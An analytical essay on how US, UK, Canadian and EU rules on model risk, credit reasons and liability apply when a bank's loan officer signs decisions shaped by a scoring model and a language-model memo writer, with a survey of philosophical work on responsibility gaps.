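Bank supervisors can inspect a lender before anyone complains and compare thousands of loans, whereas a court normally sees one disputed decision, long after someone signed it. From 2011 until April 2026, American supervisors had detailed guidance on how banks should manage their models. It covered model testing and approval thoroughly but included much less about the people who act on the results. Its replacement is shorter and less demanding, and it excludes language models.

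### The 2011 guidance

The older guidance, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), comes from two supervisors: the Federal Reserve, which is the US central bank, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter. The guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that applies statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. Such a model has three parts: one takes in data and assumptions, another calculates the estimates, and a reporting component "translates the estimates into useful business information". At the bank, the reporting component would include any page or screen that shows the officer an applicant's score.

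This guidance attributes model risk mainly to errors in a model and to misuse of a model that works as designed. For example, a bank might build a score from the records of salaried borrowers and then apply it to the self-employed. The guidance therefore expects decision makers to understand a model's limitations, which is difficult for an officer who has never seen an error rate.

An examiner could argue that rubber-stamping is a form of misuse, though the guidance does not discuss this. One way the guidance suggests handling an uncertain model is to use it only alongside other models or approaches. Suppose the bank's risk team approved the score on condition that an officer also read the bank statements. An officer with six minutes per file cannot meet that condition, so the bank is using the score in a way that nobody approved. This argument works only if the risk team wrote the condition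 down.

The guidance also divides up the work on a model.

| Role | Main task under the 2011 guidance | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Answers for the model's use and performance | Head of lending |
| Developer | Builds, tests and documents the model | Data scientists or a vendor |
| User | Works with the output and can question it | Credit officer |
| Validator | Tests the model independently and can challenge developers and users | Risk team outside lending |

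Other staff control the risk and can restrict a model's use, internal auditors check that everyone follows the policy, and the board is ultimately responsible. The owner's role could narrow an accountability gap, because if officers sign whatever the model recommends, an examiner can question the head of lending about it as well as the officers.

But the owner is accountable for the model rather than for individual loans. The guidance asks banks to keep an inventory of their models that lists each model's purpose, its expected use and the people responsible for developing and validating it. It doesn't ask them to record who or what decided each application. A bank could therefore follow the guidance closely without knowing whether its officers or its models were making its lending decisions.

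### Effective challenge

The main principle of the 2011 guidance is effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can find a model's limitations and get it changed. The Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer has the wrong incentives if their bonus depends on launching the model, lacks competence if they cannot follow the statistics, and lacks influence if the developers can ignore them.

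The credit officer would struggle on all three counts. If the bank judges her by the number of files she closes, questioning the score takes time and brings her no benefit. She probably has no statistical training, and overriding one recommendation doesn't change the next. The two agencies expected such problems, warning that users may challenge a model only weakly when it doesn't affect their own results and are less likely to question an outcome that benefits them. They wanted banks to also seek criticism from outside the business line.

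Unlike the officer, an independent validator can run hundreds of files through a model and check whether it penalizes uneven income more than repayment records justify. The guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, which gives the bank a chance to catch faults.

Effective challenge, however, is directed at the model. Suppose a validator tests the score thoroughly, corrects its treatment of the self-employed and approves it. Even if the officers then accept every recommendation without reading anything, the model has had effective challenge. A supervisor might reasonably accept this, because deferring to a well-tested model can be the best policy and the bank's depositors are no worse off if the model decides. The problem is that the bank still tells applicants, auditors and courts that the officer decided.

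### Overrides and missing outcomes

The 2011 guidance came closest to addressing the officer's own decision in a paragraph on overrides. Banks were to record the reasons for overrides and track their results. According to the guidance, a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, often means that the model needs revision.

This treats an override as information about the model rather than the person, and the guidance contains no warning about low override rates. A bank whose officers made no overrides in a year would have had nothing to explain under that paragraph. The requirement to track results was more useful because it could distinguish an officer whose overrides corrected errors from one who overrode at random.

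Lending makes this harder because a bank learns whether someone repays only if it lends to them. Suppose the system recommends lending to 700 of 1,000 applicants and declining 300. Officers decline 10 of the first group and lend to 20 of the second. The bank makes 710 loans and eventually learns how each one turned out. But its own records can't show whether any of the 290 people it refused would have repaid, so if 60 of them would have, the bank won't see those mistakes.

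The same problem affects what the agencies called outcomes analysis, in which a bank compares a model's forecasts with what happened. The self-employed man's refusal would never count as an error, however good his new contract was. The guidance did mention credit bureau data as a possible benchmark. A bank could use this data to see whether people it refused repaid other lenders, although some will not have found another lender. The bank could also lend to a small random sample of applicants whom the model would decline, and accept some losses in return for the information.

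### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve published the new guidance as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models, according to the bulletin.

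The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* has the same title as the old one but defines a model more narrowly, as a "complex" quantitative method. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A lender that automatically refused everyone with two falls in income could therefore leave that rule out of its model risk programme, even though the rule might decide more cases than the score does.

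The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may need it if they depend heavily on complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. Supervisors will not criticize a bank of any size for not complying with the guidance. According to a footnote, they may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

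The agencies kept effective challenge in a shorter form. Reviewers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. The agencies also kept the warning that a sound model can be risky if people misuse it, and they still want clear responsibility for developing, validating and monitoring each model. They dropped the reporting component, the annual review and the paragraph on overrides.

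They also defined model risk more narrowly, as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. The 2011 definition covered adverse consequences in general and listed damage to the bank's reputation as an example. A bank that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses some interest, but this financial loss is small compared with the harm the refusal may do to the borrower. Neither version was written mainly to protect applicants, and the newer one gives an examiner less reason to consider them.

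One of the new concepts, exposure, could in principle help identify who decides. The agencies use the term for how significant a model's output is to the bank's decisions, and suggest that a bank can measure it by, for example, the size of the portfolio the model affects. By that measure, a score that officers always follow and a score that they often overrule have the same exposure if both apply to $2 billion of loans. A bank could tell the two apart by giving officers closed files with altered scores and seeing whether their decisions change.

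### Why the guidance covers the score but not the memo

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI models from the guidance, describing them as "novel and rapidly evolving." If the invented bank has more than $30 billion in assets, the guidance covers its scoring model, which is an ordinary statistical model. It does not cover the language model that writes the memos, because that model is generative and produces prose instead of a quantitative estimate. The agent that collects missing documents is also excluded.

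The result is odd, because the officer mostly reads the memo. The bank's validators could spend months on the score and never examine the memo she uses to interpret it. Under the 2011 guidance, they could have argued that the memo was part of the score's reporting component, since it turns the score into something she can use. Validators had to check that reports derived from a model were accurate, complete and informative, and a memo that left out the applicant's new contract was not complete. The argument might have failed, because the memo also summarises the applicant's papers, which have nothing to do with the score. But the 2011 guidance also called for "a rigorous control process" for qualitative methods outside its definition of a model.

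The agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should determine the controls for tools outside the new guidance. A careful bank could validate its memo-writing tool as strictly as its score. An examiner at a less careful bank still has one basis for asking about the memo, because the guidance covers misuse of the score, and presenting a sound score in a slanted memo is arguably misuse.

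| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance | OCC framework of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model | Covered | Covered, mainly at larger banks | Less relevant |
| Memo writer | Arguably covered, as part of the score's reporting component | Excluded | Covered |
| Document agent | Probably not a model, but should have controls | Excluded | Covered |
| Officer's own decision | Only through the analysis of overrides | Not addressed directly | Part of human oversight |
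| Force | Supervisors expected banks to follow it | No criticism for non-compliance | Sets no expectations for banks |

Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the same bank's score and memo would count together because they jointly influence the decision, whereas the American guidance separates them according to the technology each one uses.

In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. By August they had published no timeline, according to *SR 26-2 regulates your models, not your AI agents*, a blog post by CIMCON, a vendor of model risk software. As of early December 2026, they do not appear to have issued the request.

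### The OCC's "Super Intelligence" framework

On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which gives its examiners a framework for examining how banks use "super intelligence". The OCC takes the term from a recent executive order and explains in a footnote that it covers the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and potential. A language model that drafts credit memos is therefore "super intelligence" in the OCC's sense. In another footnote, the OCC states that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, since the April guidance covers the others.

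The OCC framework has 16 components, including one on human oversight and one on accountability. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, distinguishes two kinds of oversight. A human in the loop reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, while a human on the loop actively monitors the system and has the authority and "practical ability" to intervene. How closely people need to be involved may depend on the possible consequences, the system's autonomy, whether its actions can be reversed and how many cases it handles.

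The credit officer is in the loop by this definition, because every loan requires her approval. The law firm's summary makes practical ability part of the definition only for the person on the loop, though an approver needs it just as much. An examiner could still ask what "review" consists of at 80 files a day, because the number of cases is one of the factors the OCC lists.

To establish accountability, the board and senior management may name an executive and an owner for each use of AI, assign responsibilities and receive reports on important uses. At the bank, the head of lending might own the memo writer, including the instructions that treat any fall in income as a warning sign. An examiner would then know whom to ask about those instructions. This owner answers for a whole class of memos, which is useful when a fault affects thousands of applicants but less useful for finding out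 who decided one man's loan application.

The framework also includes an illustrative method for sorting AI systems into risk tiers. The OCC suggests that a bank may classify them by potential consequences, "transfer of agency" and degree of human oversight, rather than by how sophisticated the technology is. Transfer of agency presumably means how far a system acts in place of a person. This is a better starting point than the April guidance, which excluded the memo writer because of its technology. If officers almost never question the memo, examiners who consider what happens in practice would find that the officers have transferred much of their agency to the system.

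However, the OCC's own example suggests that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. That is sensible, because an agent can move money before anyone notices. But the bank could describe its memo writer as internal drafting assistance and put it in a low risk tier, even if the memos determined most of its loan decisions.

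Counting human oversight as a factor creates a second problem, because a bank that treats the officer's signature as strong oversight may see the memo writer as less risky and apply weaker controls to it. Those weaker controls might leave out the tests that would show how little the signature adds. An examiner could avoid this by asking for evidence of oversight, such as the share of deliberately planted errors that officers catch, before giving credit for it.

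The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), and the framework creates no enforceable standard. Banks will presumably read it anyway, because it indicates what an examiner may ask, but a bank that ignored the pages on human oversight would not have broken any rule. Under the framework, examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk.

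The OCC also prepared its framework "with the assistance of SI", and states in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. A senior official signed the framework. The OCC is more open about this than many organisations, and editing suggests more work than a signature alone. Still, a reader can't tell whether a person or a language model proposed the three factors for classifying risk, or chose the example about drafting assistance. An auditor reading the credit officer's file has the same difficulty. Not knowing matters less in the OCC's case, because anyone can read the framework and criticise it on its merits, whereas the self-employed man has never seen his memo.

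### State examiners

Most American banks are far smaller than $30 billion. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported in September that state agencies help supervise about 79 per cent of US banks. The agencies' umbrella group had just published questions, documents to request and risk tiers that state examiners may use when inspecting a bank's AI.

The playbook could matter most at banks that the federal guidance largely leaves to their own risk management. A small lender may buy its scoring model and its memo-writing tool from the same vendor and have nobody who can validate either. Its examiner could still learn a lot from questions such as how many files each officer handles, what she opens before signing, and who wrote the instructions for the memos. These questions require no technical knowledge, and the bank could answer them from its staffing records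 and logs.

By June, federal examiners had also begun to ask about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. So a bank cannot expect to avoid questions about generative AI, even though the April guidance excludes it.

### The reasons for a refusal

Model risk guidance mainly protects the bank, but American credit law gives applicants a right to learn why they were refused credit, which they can enforce in court against small and large lenders alike. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants that they may ask for them. Saying that they missed a qualifying score or didn't meet the lender's internal standards isn't enough. The lender must give the reasons that actually led to the refusal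 and can't substitute a plausible one from a list.

Under the official commentary on Regulation B, if a scoring system refused an applicant, the reasons the lender gives must relate to the factors the system scored. If a person judged the application, the reasons must relate to factors in the applicant's record that this person actually reviewed. To write an accurate letter, a lender therefore has to know how it reached the decision and who reviewed which factors.

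The self-employed man's letter gives irregular income as the reason. The bank would say this is accurate because the memo gave that reason and the officer accepted it. But the officer reviewed a description of his income and never opened the bank statements. If she made the decision, it is debatable whether she reviewed that part of his record. If the language model in effect made it, neither of the commentary's two categories fits well, since the model is not a person and did not calculate a score.

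The reason in the memo may also not be what produced the recommendation, because a language model can write a convincing explanation that does not match how it reached its answer. The bank could check by running the file again with steadier income and everything else unchanged. If the model still recommended declining, "irregular income" would probably not be the principal reason, and the letter would be wrong even though the officer had signed it in good faith.

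Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged, while recognising that AI's complexity and opacity can make outcomes harder to explain. The duty to give reasons is therefore the firmest US rule that applies to this loan. It gives the applicant specific reasons he can respond to, but does not require the bank to let a person decide or to tell him that a language model was involved.

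### British and Canadian rules

Other supervisors define models more broadly. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations in a 2023 statement, SS1/23. Its definition of a model includes qualitative outputs, so it is easier to count a credit memo as a model under the UK definition than under the American one. *Agent Risk Management*, by the blogger quintona, lists the statement's five principles, which cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and ways of reducing risk. However, the statement applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements, which leaves out many smaller lenders.

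Canada's banking supervisor goes further in its revised guideline on model risk, E-23, which is due to take effect on 1 May 2027 for all federally regulated financial institutions. The guideline expressly counts AI and machine learning methods as models and does not limit a model's results to numbers. A Canadian bank would probably have to manage its memo writer as a model, with more or less effort depending on the risk. A validator would then see the memo, but that alone would not show whether officers read anything else.

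British regulators have also begun to doubt that checking individual outputs is the right safeguard. According to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article on Risk.net, executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of financial authorities, consider it inadequate to put a person over each output. They want institutions to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process. The UK already has rules on the personal accountability of senior managers that could support this approach. Regulated firms have similar doubts, though they have an obvious interest in lighter validation. Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) reports that at Bank of England roundtables in February 2026, participants from these firms said that traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agentic systems spread,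 and that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop. Firms wanted to rely more on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes.

With such a change, the bank would judge the head of lending by how well the lending process works, including how the memos describe people and how much time officers have. It would also reduce the pressure to pretend that a signature on every file is a review.

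### Is flexible guidance enough?

American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* says the agencies may have left generative AI out of the guidance because no fixed framework could keep up with the pace of change, but that existing expectations on risk management still apply. The article also says that the 2011 guidance dealt with the risk of using bad models, while the new guidance recognises that not using models is risky too. For example, a bank could lose money if paperwork meant to prevent losses delayed a better fraud detection system by a year.

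Applying the old guidance rigidly to language models had also created uncertainty that slowed careful projects, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. A validator can test a credit score against past defaults, but has no equally simple test for text that may differ each time the model generates it. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, points out that even without new rules, examiners have some tools to check that these systems operate safely.

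The second American Banker article accepts that the old framework fitted badly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It also cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that SR 11-7 was legally a rule although the agencies had issued it as guidance. This finding can support either side. If guidance had been binding banks without the procedure Congress requires for rules, the agencies had good reason to make the new version clearly voluntary. But if they think some protections should be binding, they now have to write an actual rule, which they haven't done for generative AI.

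Some officials want binding limits. State attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction from the banking agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, according to Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. Those policies affect more than AI, but they matter here because an examiner who found officers signing memos they had not read would need some way to make the bank respond. The remaining power over unsafe or unsound practices is a poor fit, because a bank that wrongly refuses a few hundred good borrowers is unlikely to be unsafe.

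More rules of the same kind might not help much either. Shankar S, responding as an individual to an FSB consultation, observes that the 12 proposed "sound practices" list things an institution should have, such as a governance framework and monitoring. None defines when an institution may justifiably rely on a decision shaped by AI, or how it could show that its governance was working when it made that decision. The 2011 guidance had a similar weakness.

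The pace of change is a good reason not to prescribe how banks should validate language models, but a much weaker reason to stop asking about the people who use them. An officer still needs about 20 minutes to read three years of bank statements, as was the case before language models existed. The agencies could restore the paragraph on overrides, extend it to unusually low override rates and ask how long a proper review takes, without first deciding how to test a credit memo.

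## Who answers for a decision the approver did not really make?

Suppose the self-employed man would have repaid his loan, and the bank refused him only because the memo left out his new contract. Accountability in Bovens's sense covers both an explanation and possible consequences, and one party may have to explain the refusal while another compensates him or faces discipline. The parties that might be accountable are the officer who signed, the bank, and the company that supplied the system. Some philosophers argue that nobody is fully responsible.

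### The approver, because she signed

The case for holding the officer responsible rests on her consent. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes the traditional rule that a person who operates a machine as its maker specified signals that she accepts responsibility for the results. A signature makes that acceptance more explicit, and it also gives the applicant and the auditor one person to question.

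But Matthias says the rule holds a person responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can freely choose between alternatives. An operator can learn from a machine's manual what the machine will do, which helps to meet these conditions. His example is a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody would hold the technician responsible. The credit officer's position is similar, because she has never seen an error rate and knows little about the applicant beyond what is in the memo.

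One argument for blaming the officer is that she knew she hadn't read the file and, unlike the technician, could have told her manager that six minutes was too short or refused to sign. This argument is fair if she never raised the problem, but weaker if she complained and got the same queue the next day.

Maximilian Kiener defends a more limited form of responsibility in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022). He asks whether people can take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by saying so, much as they can give consent. He argues that they can't accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever a system does, but they can make themselves answerable for it. On this view, the officer's signature obliges her to explain the refusal but doesn't prove that she was at fault. Even "I read only the memo" would be a useful explanation, because an auditor would then ask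 why she read nothing else.

### The organisation, because it set the conditions

The bank chose the memo writer, set the queue at 80 files a day and required the officer to justify her decision only when she disagreed with the memo. She controlled none of this. The refusal is also legally the bank's, regardless of who made the decision, because she signed on the bank's behalf.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) worry in *Humanwashing* that organisations use people like her to avoid this responsibility. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for language about a "human in the loop" that makes a system look as good as possible without showing what the person does. They cite Ben Green's argument that human oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed algorithms and escape accountability for the harm.

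One difficulty with blaming an organisation is that it has "no soul to blame and no body to kick", a phrase Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) quote in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that bureaucracies and companies caused this kind of trouble long before AI. Philosophers call it the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to a bad outcome but none contributes enough to be clearly culpable. At the bank, a product team wrote the instruction about falls in income, the finance department decided how many officers to hire, and the risk team approved the score. A fine would cost the shareholders money, though they did none of these things.

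Still, the bank, unlike the officer, can compensate the applicant and correct the next memo. Requiring the bank to name one manager responsible for the whole lending process would also reduce the problem of many hands, because that manager could not blame another department so easily.

### The provider, because it shaped the advice

Suppose the bank had bought its memo-writing software from a vendor. Baum and colleagues argue that a vendor should answer if the customer sets sensible rules and checks the results conscientiously, but the system doesn't follow the rules. For example, the bank might require every memo to list the applicant's current contracts, but the software might skip some, and only the vendor could have designed it to comply.

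The vendor would object that it did not choose the six minutes and could not have predicted this memo. Matthias makes a similar case for the makers of machines that learn. He imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have foreseen this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The vendor would have the same excuse even if the bank's language model does not learn from each file, since nobody can predict every sentence the model will write.

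Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, explains why this excuse is incomplete. He describes an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict, without trying to identify the risks. When it injures bystanders, she is to blame for her lack of care, even though she could not have foreseen the accident. Similarly, a vendor can test how often memos omit a contract, even though it can't foresee what a memo will say about one man. If it found that 3 per cent of them did and told the bank, the bank would bear more of the responsibility for relying on them.

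The bank could also make the vendor promise to pay when something goes wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models such promises by firms that offer human backup for AI-produced work. Because a customer can't prove every failure, the promised sum must be larger than the loss to cover the customer on average. If the customer can prove only half of the failures, for example, the sum must be at least twice the loss. But English courts may refuse to enforce a sum out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest. Bauer runs a compliance firm, and the model's figures are calibrated, not estimated from real contracts. The vendor's payment would also go to the bank, not to the man it refused.

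### Nobody fully, because knowledge and control are split

Matthias concludes that in a growing class of cases nobody has enough control over a learning machine to be responsible for what it does. He calls this the responsibility gap. Society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that its usual ways of assigning responsibility will fail.

He considers having a human expert verify each result, but dismisses this as a "trivial solution". His example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He reasons that if every machine could have an expert to check it, nobody would need the machine. He does not consider an arrangement like the bank's, which keeps the expert but gives her too little time to check the results.

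Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias's gap is only one of four, and that systems which do not learn can cause them too.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone to blame, because they intended the harm or could have foreseen and prevented it | The officer, the product team and the vendor each have a plausible excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | The officer can't tell the man why his income counted as irregular |
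| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their actions to a public forum | A benefits office can't explain a refusal because its contractor keeps the software secret |
| Active responsibility | People who know they should prevent harm, and are able and motivated to do so | The product team thinks only about how quickly the memos appear |

A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. If the memo writer gave clearer reasons, the officer could explain more to the applicant, but the product team would have no more reason to care about him. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore criticise "solutionism", the belief that a new technical or legal tool will be enough. They also describe how public accountability weakens as agencies automate, because discretion moves from the officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public rarely sees.

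When responsibility for an accident is hard to assign, people may blame the nearest human operator, who had limited control over the technological system. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the operator takes the blame, which protects the system rather than a person.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank. This misled them, and they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Two weeks later a newspaper headline blamed "human error", although managers had known for weeks before the accident about problems with a clogged pipe and had chosen not to shut down the reactor.

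Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The people in these cases made mistakes, and the idea of a crumple zone doesn't excuse them. Elish objects that attention to their mistakes hides the choices of people who had as much control or more. The bank could dismiss its officer, apologise to the applicant, and still keep both the memo writer and the six-minute queue.

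### Do such gaps exist, and do they matter?

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a gap in responsibility. He argues against both those who would halt AI because of such a gap and those who hope to bridge it. He sees responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology. That is plausible over the long run, since courts and employers have adapted to many machines, but it is less helpful to a man whose bank has not yet adapted.

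Königs leaves open whether responsibility gaps exist but doubts that they matter much. He defines a gap as a case in which an autonomous system's autonomy makes it unfair to blame anyone for what the system did. If someone was careless or malicious, that person is to blame, so gaps could occur only where everyone took due care. He challenges those who worry about gaps to say when that happens. He also rejects the fear that gaps would encourage carelessness, because careless people would still be blameworthy.

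This argument works well against the bank as a whole. The bank gave its officer six minutes for a file that takes 20 to read, and never tested what the memos left out. That was careless, so Königs would probably find no responsibility gap. But he sets aside the problem of many hands, and the engineer in his example builds, programs and operates her vehicle alone. At the bank, each department could say that its own part was reasonable, and his argument doesn't establish who was careless.

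Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that troubles nobody. This is mostly a point about words. Königs could drop the word "gap" and say that some harm is nobody's fault and that people can live with it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a version of that view defended by Simpson and Müller. They argue that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and that society accepts this if the risk is as low as feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, while for AI this is still in dispute. Their objection works well for self-driving cars but less well for the loan, because the bank can easily find out how long it takes to read three years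 of statements.

In *AI and Responsibility* (2025), Kiener reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Matthias, that AI creates too many responsible people rather than too few. He holds that a person must answer for a harm if she helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong. His model case is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but he owes the parents an account of what happened, and it would be callous of him to tell them that the death had nothing to do with him.

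The same holds when several people cause a harm together. In one of Kiener's examples, a car's software mistakes a gap in fog for clear weather and speeds up, and the car skids because its owner has fitted tyres with less grip. Neither cause would have been enough alone, but the software engineer and the owner must both answer for the crash. Kiener rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. On this view, the loan officer, the product team, the head of lending and the vendor would each owe the applicant an explanation, and none could refuse by pointing to the others.

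The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer for a harm only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against causing it. Kiener replies that an earlier opportunity to take precautions is enough. This reply shifts attention from the officer, who had six minutes and no hint of a missing contract, to the head of lending, who had months to test the memos or hire more staff.

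But a duty to explain is a modest form of responsibility. A customer could receive four honest explanations and still have no loan and no compensation. Baum and colleagues, who include Kiener, accept that their account doesn't settle who must pay. They regard deciding the order in which to question several answerable parties as a manageable governance problem.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes replacing the single idea of a responsibility gap with two, one about knowledge and one about control. The bank has both kinds of problem, but someone is still responsible for the refusal, because people at the bank chose the instruction and the workload and could have chosen differently. But the file names only the officer, who had the least control over either.

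### Fines under the AI Act

Once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027, national authorities will be able to fine both providers and deployers that break them. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, though small firms face the lower of the two. For a bank with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. These fines can apply to breaches of Article 26, so a bank could be fined for failing to support its officers. The Act sets no such maximum for a missing or inadequate FRIA and leaves that penalty to national law.

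These fines put pressure on the organisations that control the system and its use, but the officer does not face one. The money goes to the state, so even a very large fine would not compensate the applicant.

### The two liability directives

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people who sue over harm caused by AI. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that it has no successor.

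This applicant may have lost little. The proposal excluded cases in which an AI system only advised a person who then made the decision. Wilson and colleagues point out that this exclusion rewarded organisations for claiming that a person was involved, however vaguely they described that person's role. The officer's signature might therefore have put the refusal outside the directive, even if she had read nothing beyond the memo.

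The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. As Bauer explains, it also requires companies to disclose evidence and lets courts presume a defect or its effect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules would suit a claim about a language model, but the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. A refused loan is a purely financial loss, so the directive gives the applicant no claim against the vendor of the memo writer.

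### Senior managers in the UK

British law comes closest to naming a person other than the officer. If the bank has a British subsidiary, each senior manager there must have a written statement of responsibilities under the senior managers regime, which began in 2016. If the subsidiary breaks a regulatory rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise that manager, but only if they prove that he or she did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take.

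A regulator has already applied the standard to a manager who relied too easily on a supplier. TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new IT platform in 2018, and many of them lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to make sure that a supplier was ready. TSB itself had already paid £48.65 million in fines. By the same reasoning, a head of lending who accepted a vendor's assurances about its memos without testing them could be penalised.

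With the memo writer, reasonable steps might include testing it on closed files, checking how long officers spend on each case and acting on the results. A head of lending who saw that officers averaged four minutes per case and did nothing would have a poor defence. Another rule requires senior managers to delegate "to an appropriate person" and oversee the work effectively. It assumes that the manager knows about the delegation and the recipient is human. When delegation is implicit, a regulator would probably have to argue that the manager failed to notice it.

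In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the Financial Conduct Authority to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI harms consumers. Clearer guidance would help managers as well as regulators, because managers can't easily tell how much testing is enough.

### One refused loan

Suppose the man borrows €15,000 from another lender over four years, at 11 per cent interest instead of the 7 per cent his own bank would have charged. The refusal costs him about €1,370 in extra interest. His recourse depends on where he lives and which rules apply.

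| Route | Who explains | Who pays him | Who may face a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from December 2027 | The bank | Nobody, from the fine | The bank or the provider |
| EU data protection law | The bank | The bank, if a breach caused his loss | The bank |
| EU consumer credit law | The bank | Depends on national law | The bank |
| New Product Liability Directive | Nobody, because it does not cover his loss | Nobody | Nobody |
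| US credit law | The bank | The bank, if it broke the law and caused his loss | The bank |
| UK senior managers regime | The senior manager, to the regulator | Nobody | The senior manager |
| The bank's own discipline | The officer, to her manager | Nobody | The officer |

In the EU, his best chance of an explanation may be the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, give his own view and request a review of the decision. He has these rights even if the processing isn't the only basis for the decision, so he can still use them when an officer has signed it. He could send in his contract and might still get the loan. But if another officer reviewed the case from the same memo, the bank could repeat its mistake.

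Compensation is much harder to obtain. Lenders are generally free to refuse, so a mistaken refusal is not unlawful in itself. Under data protection law, he would have to show that the bank broke a rule, for example by taking what was really an automated decision without the required safeguards, and that this caused his loss. To prove the second point, he would need evidence that a proper review would have ended in a loan. His lawyer could easily cost more than his €1,370 loss. A consumer organisation might sue on behalf of a thousand similar applicants, whose losses would total about €1.4 million, but it would first have to find them.

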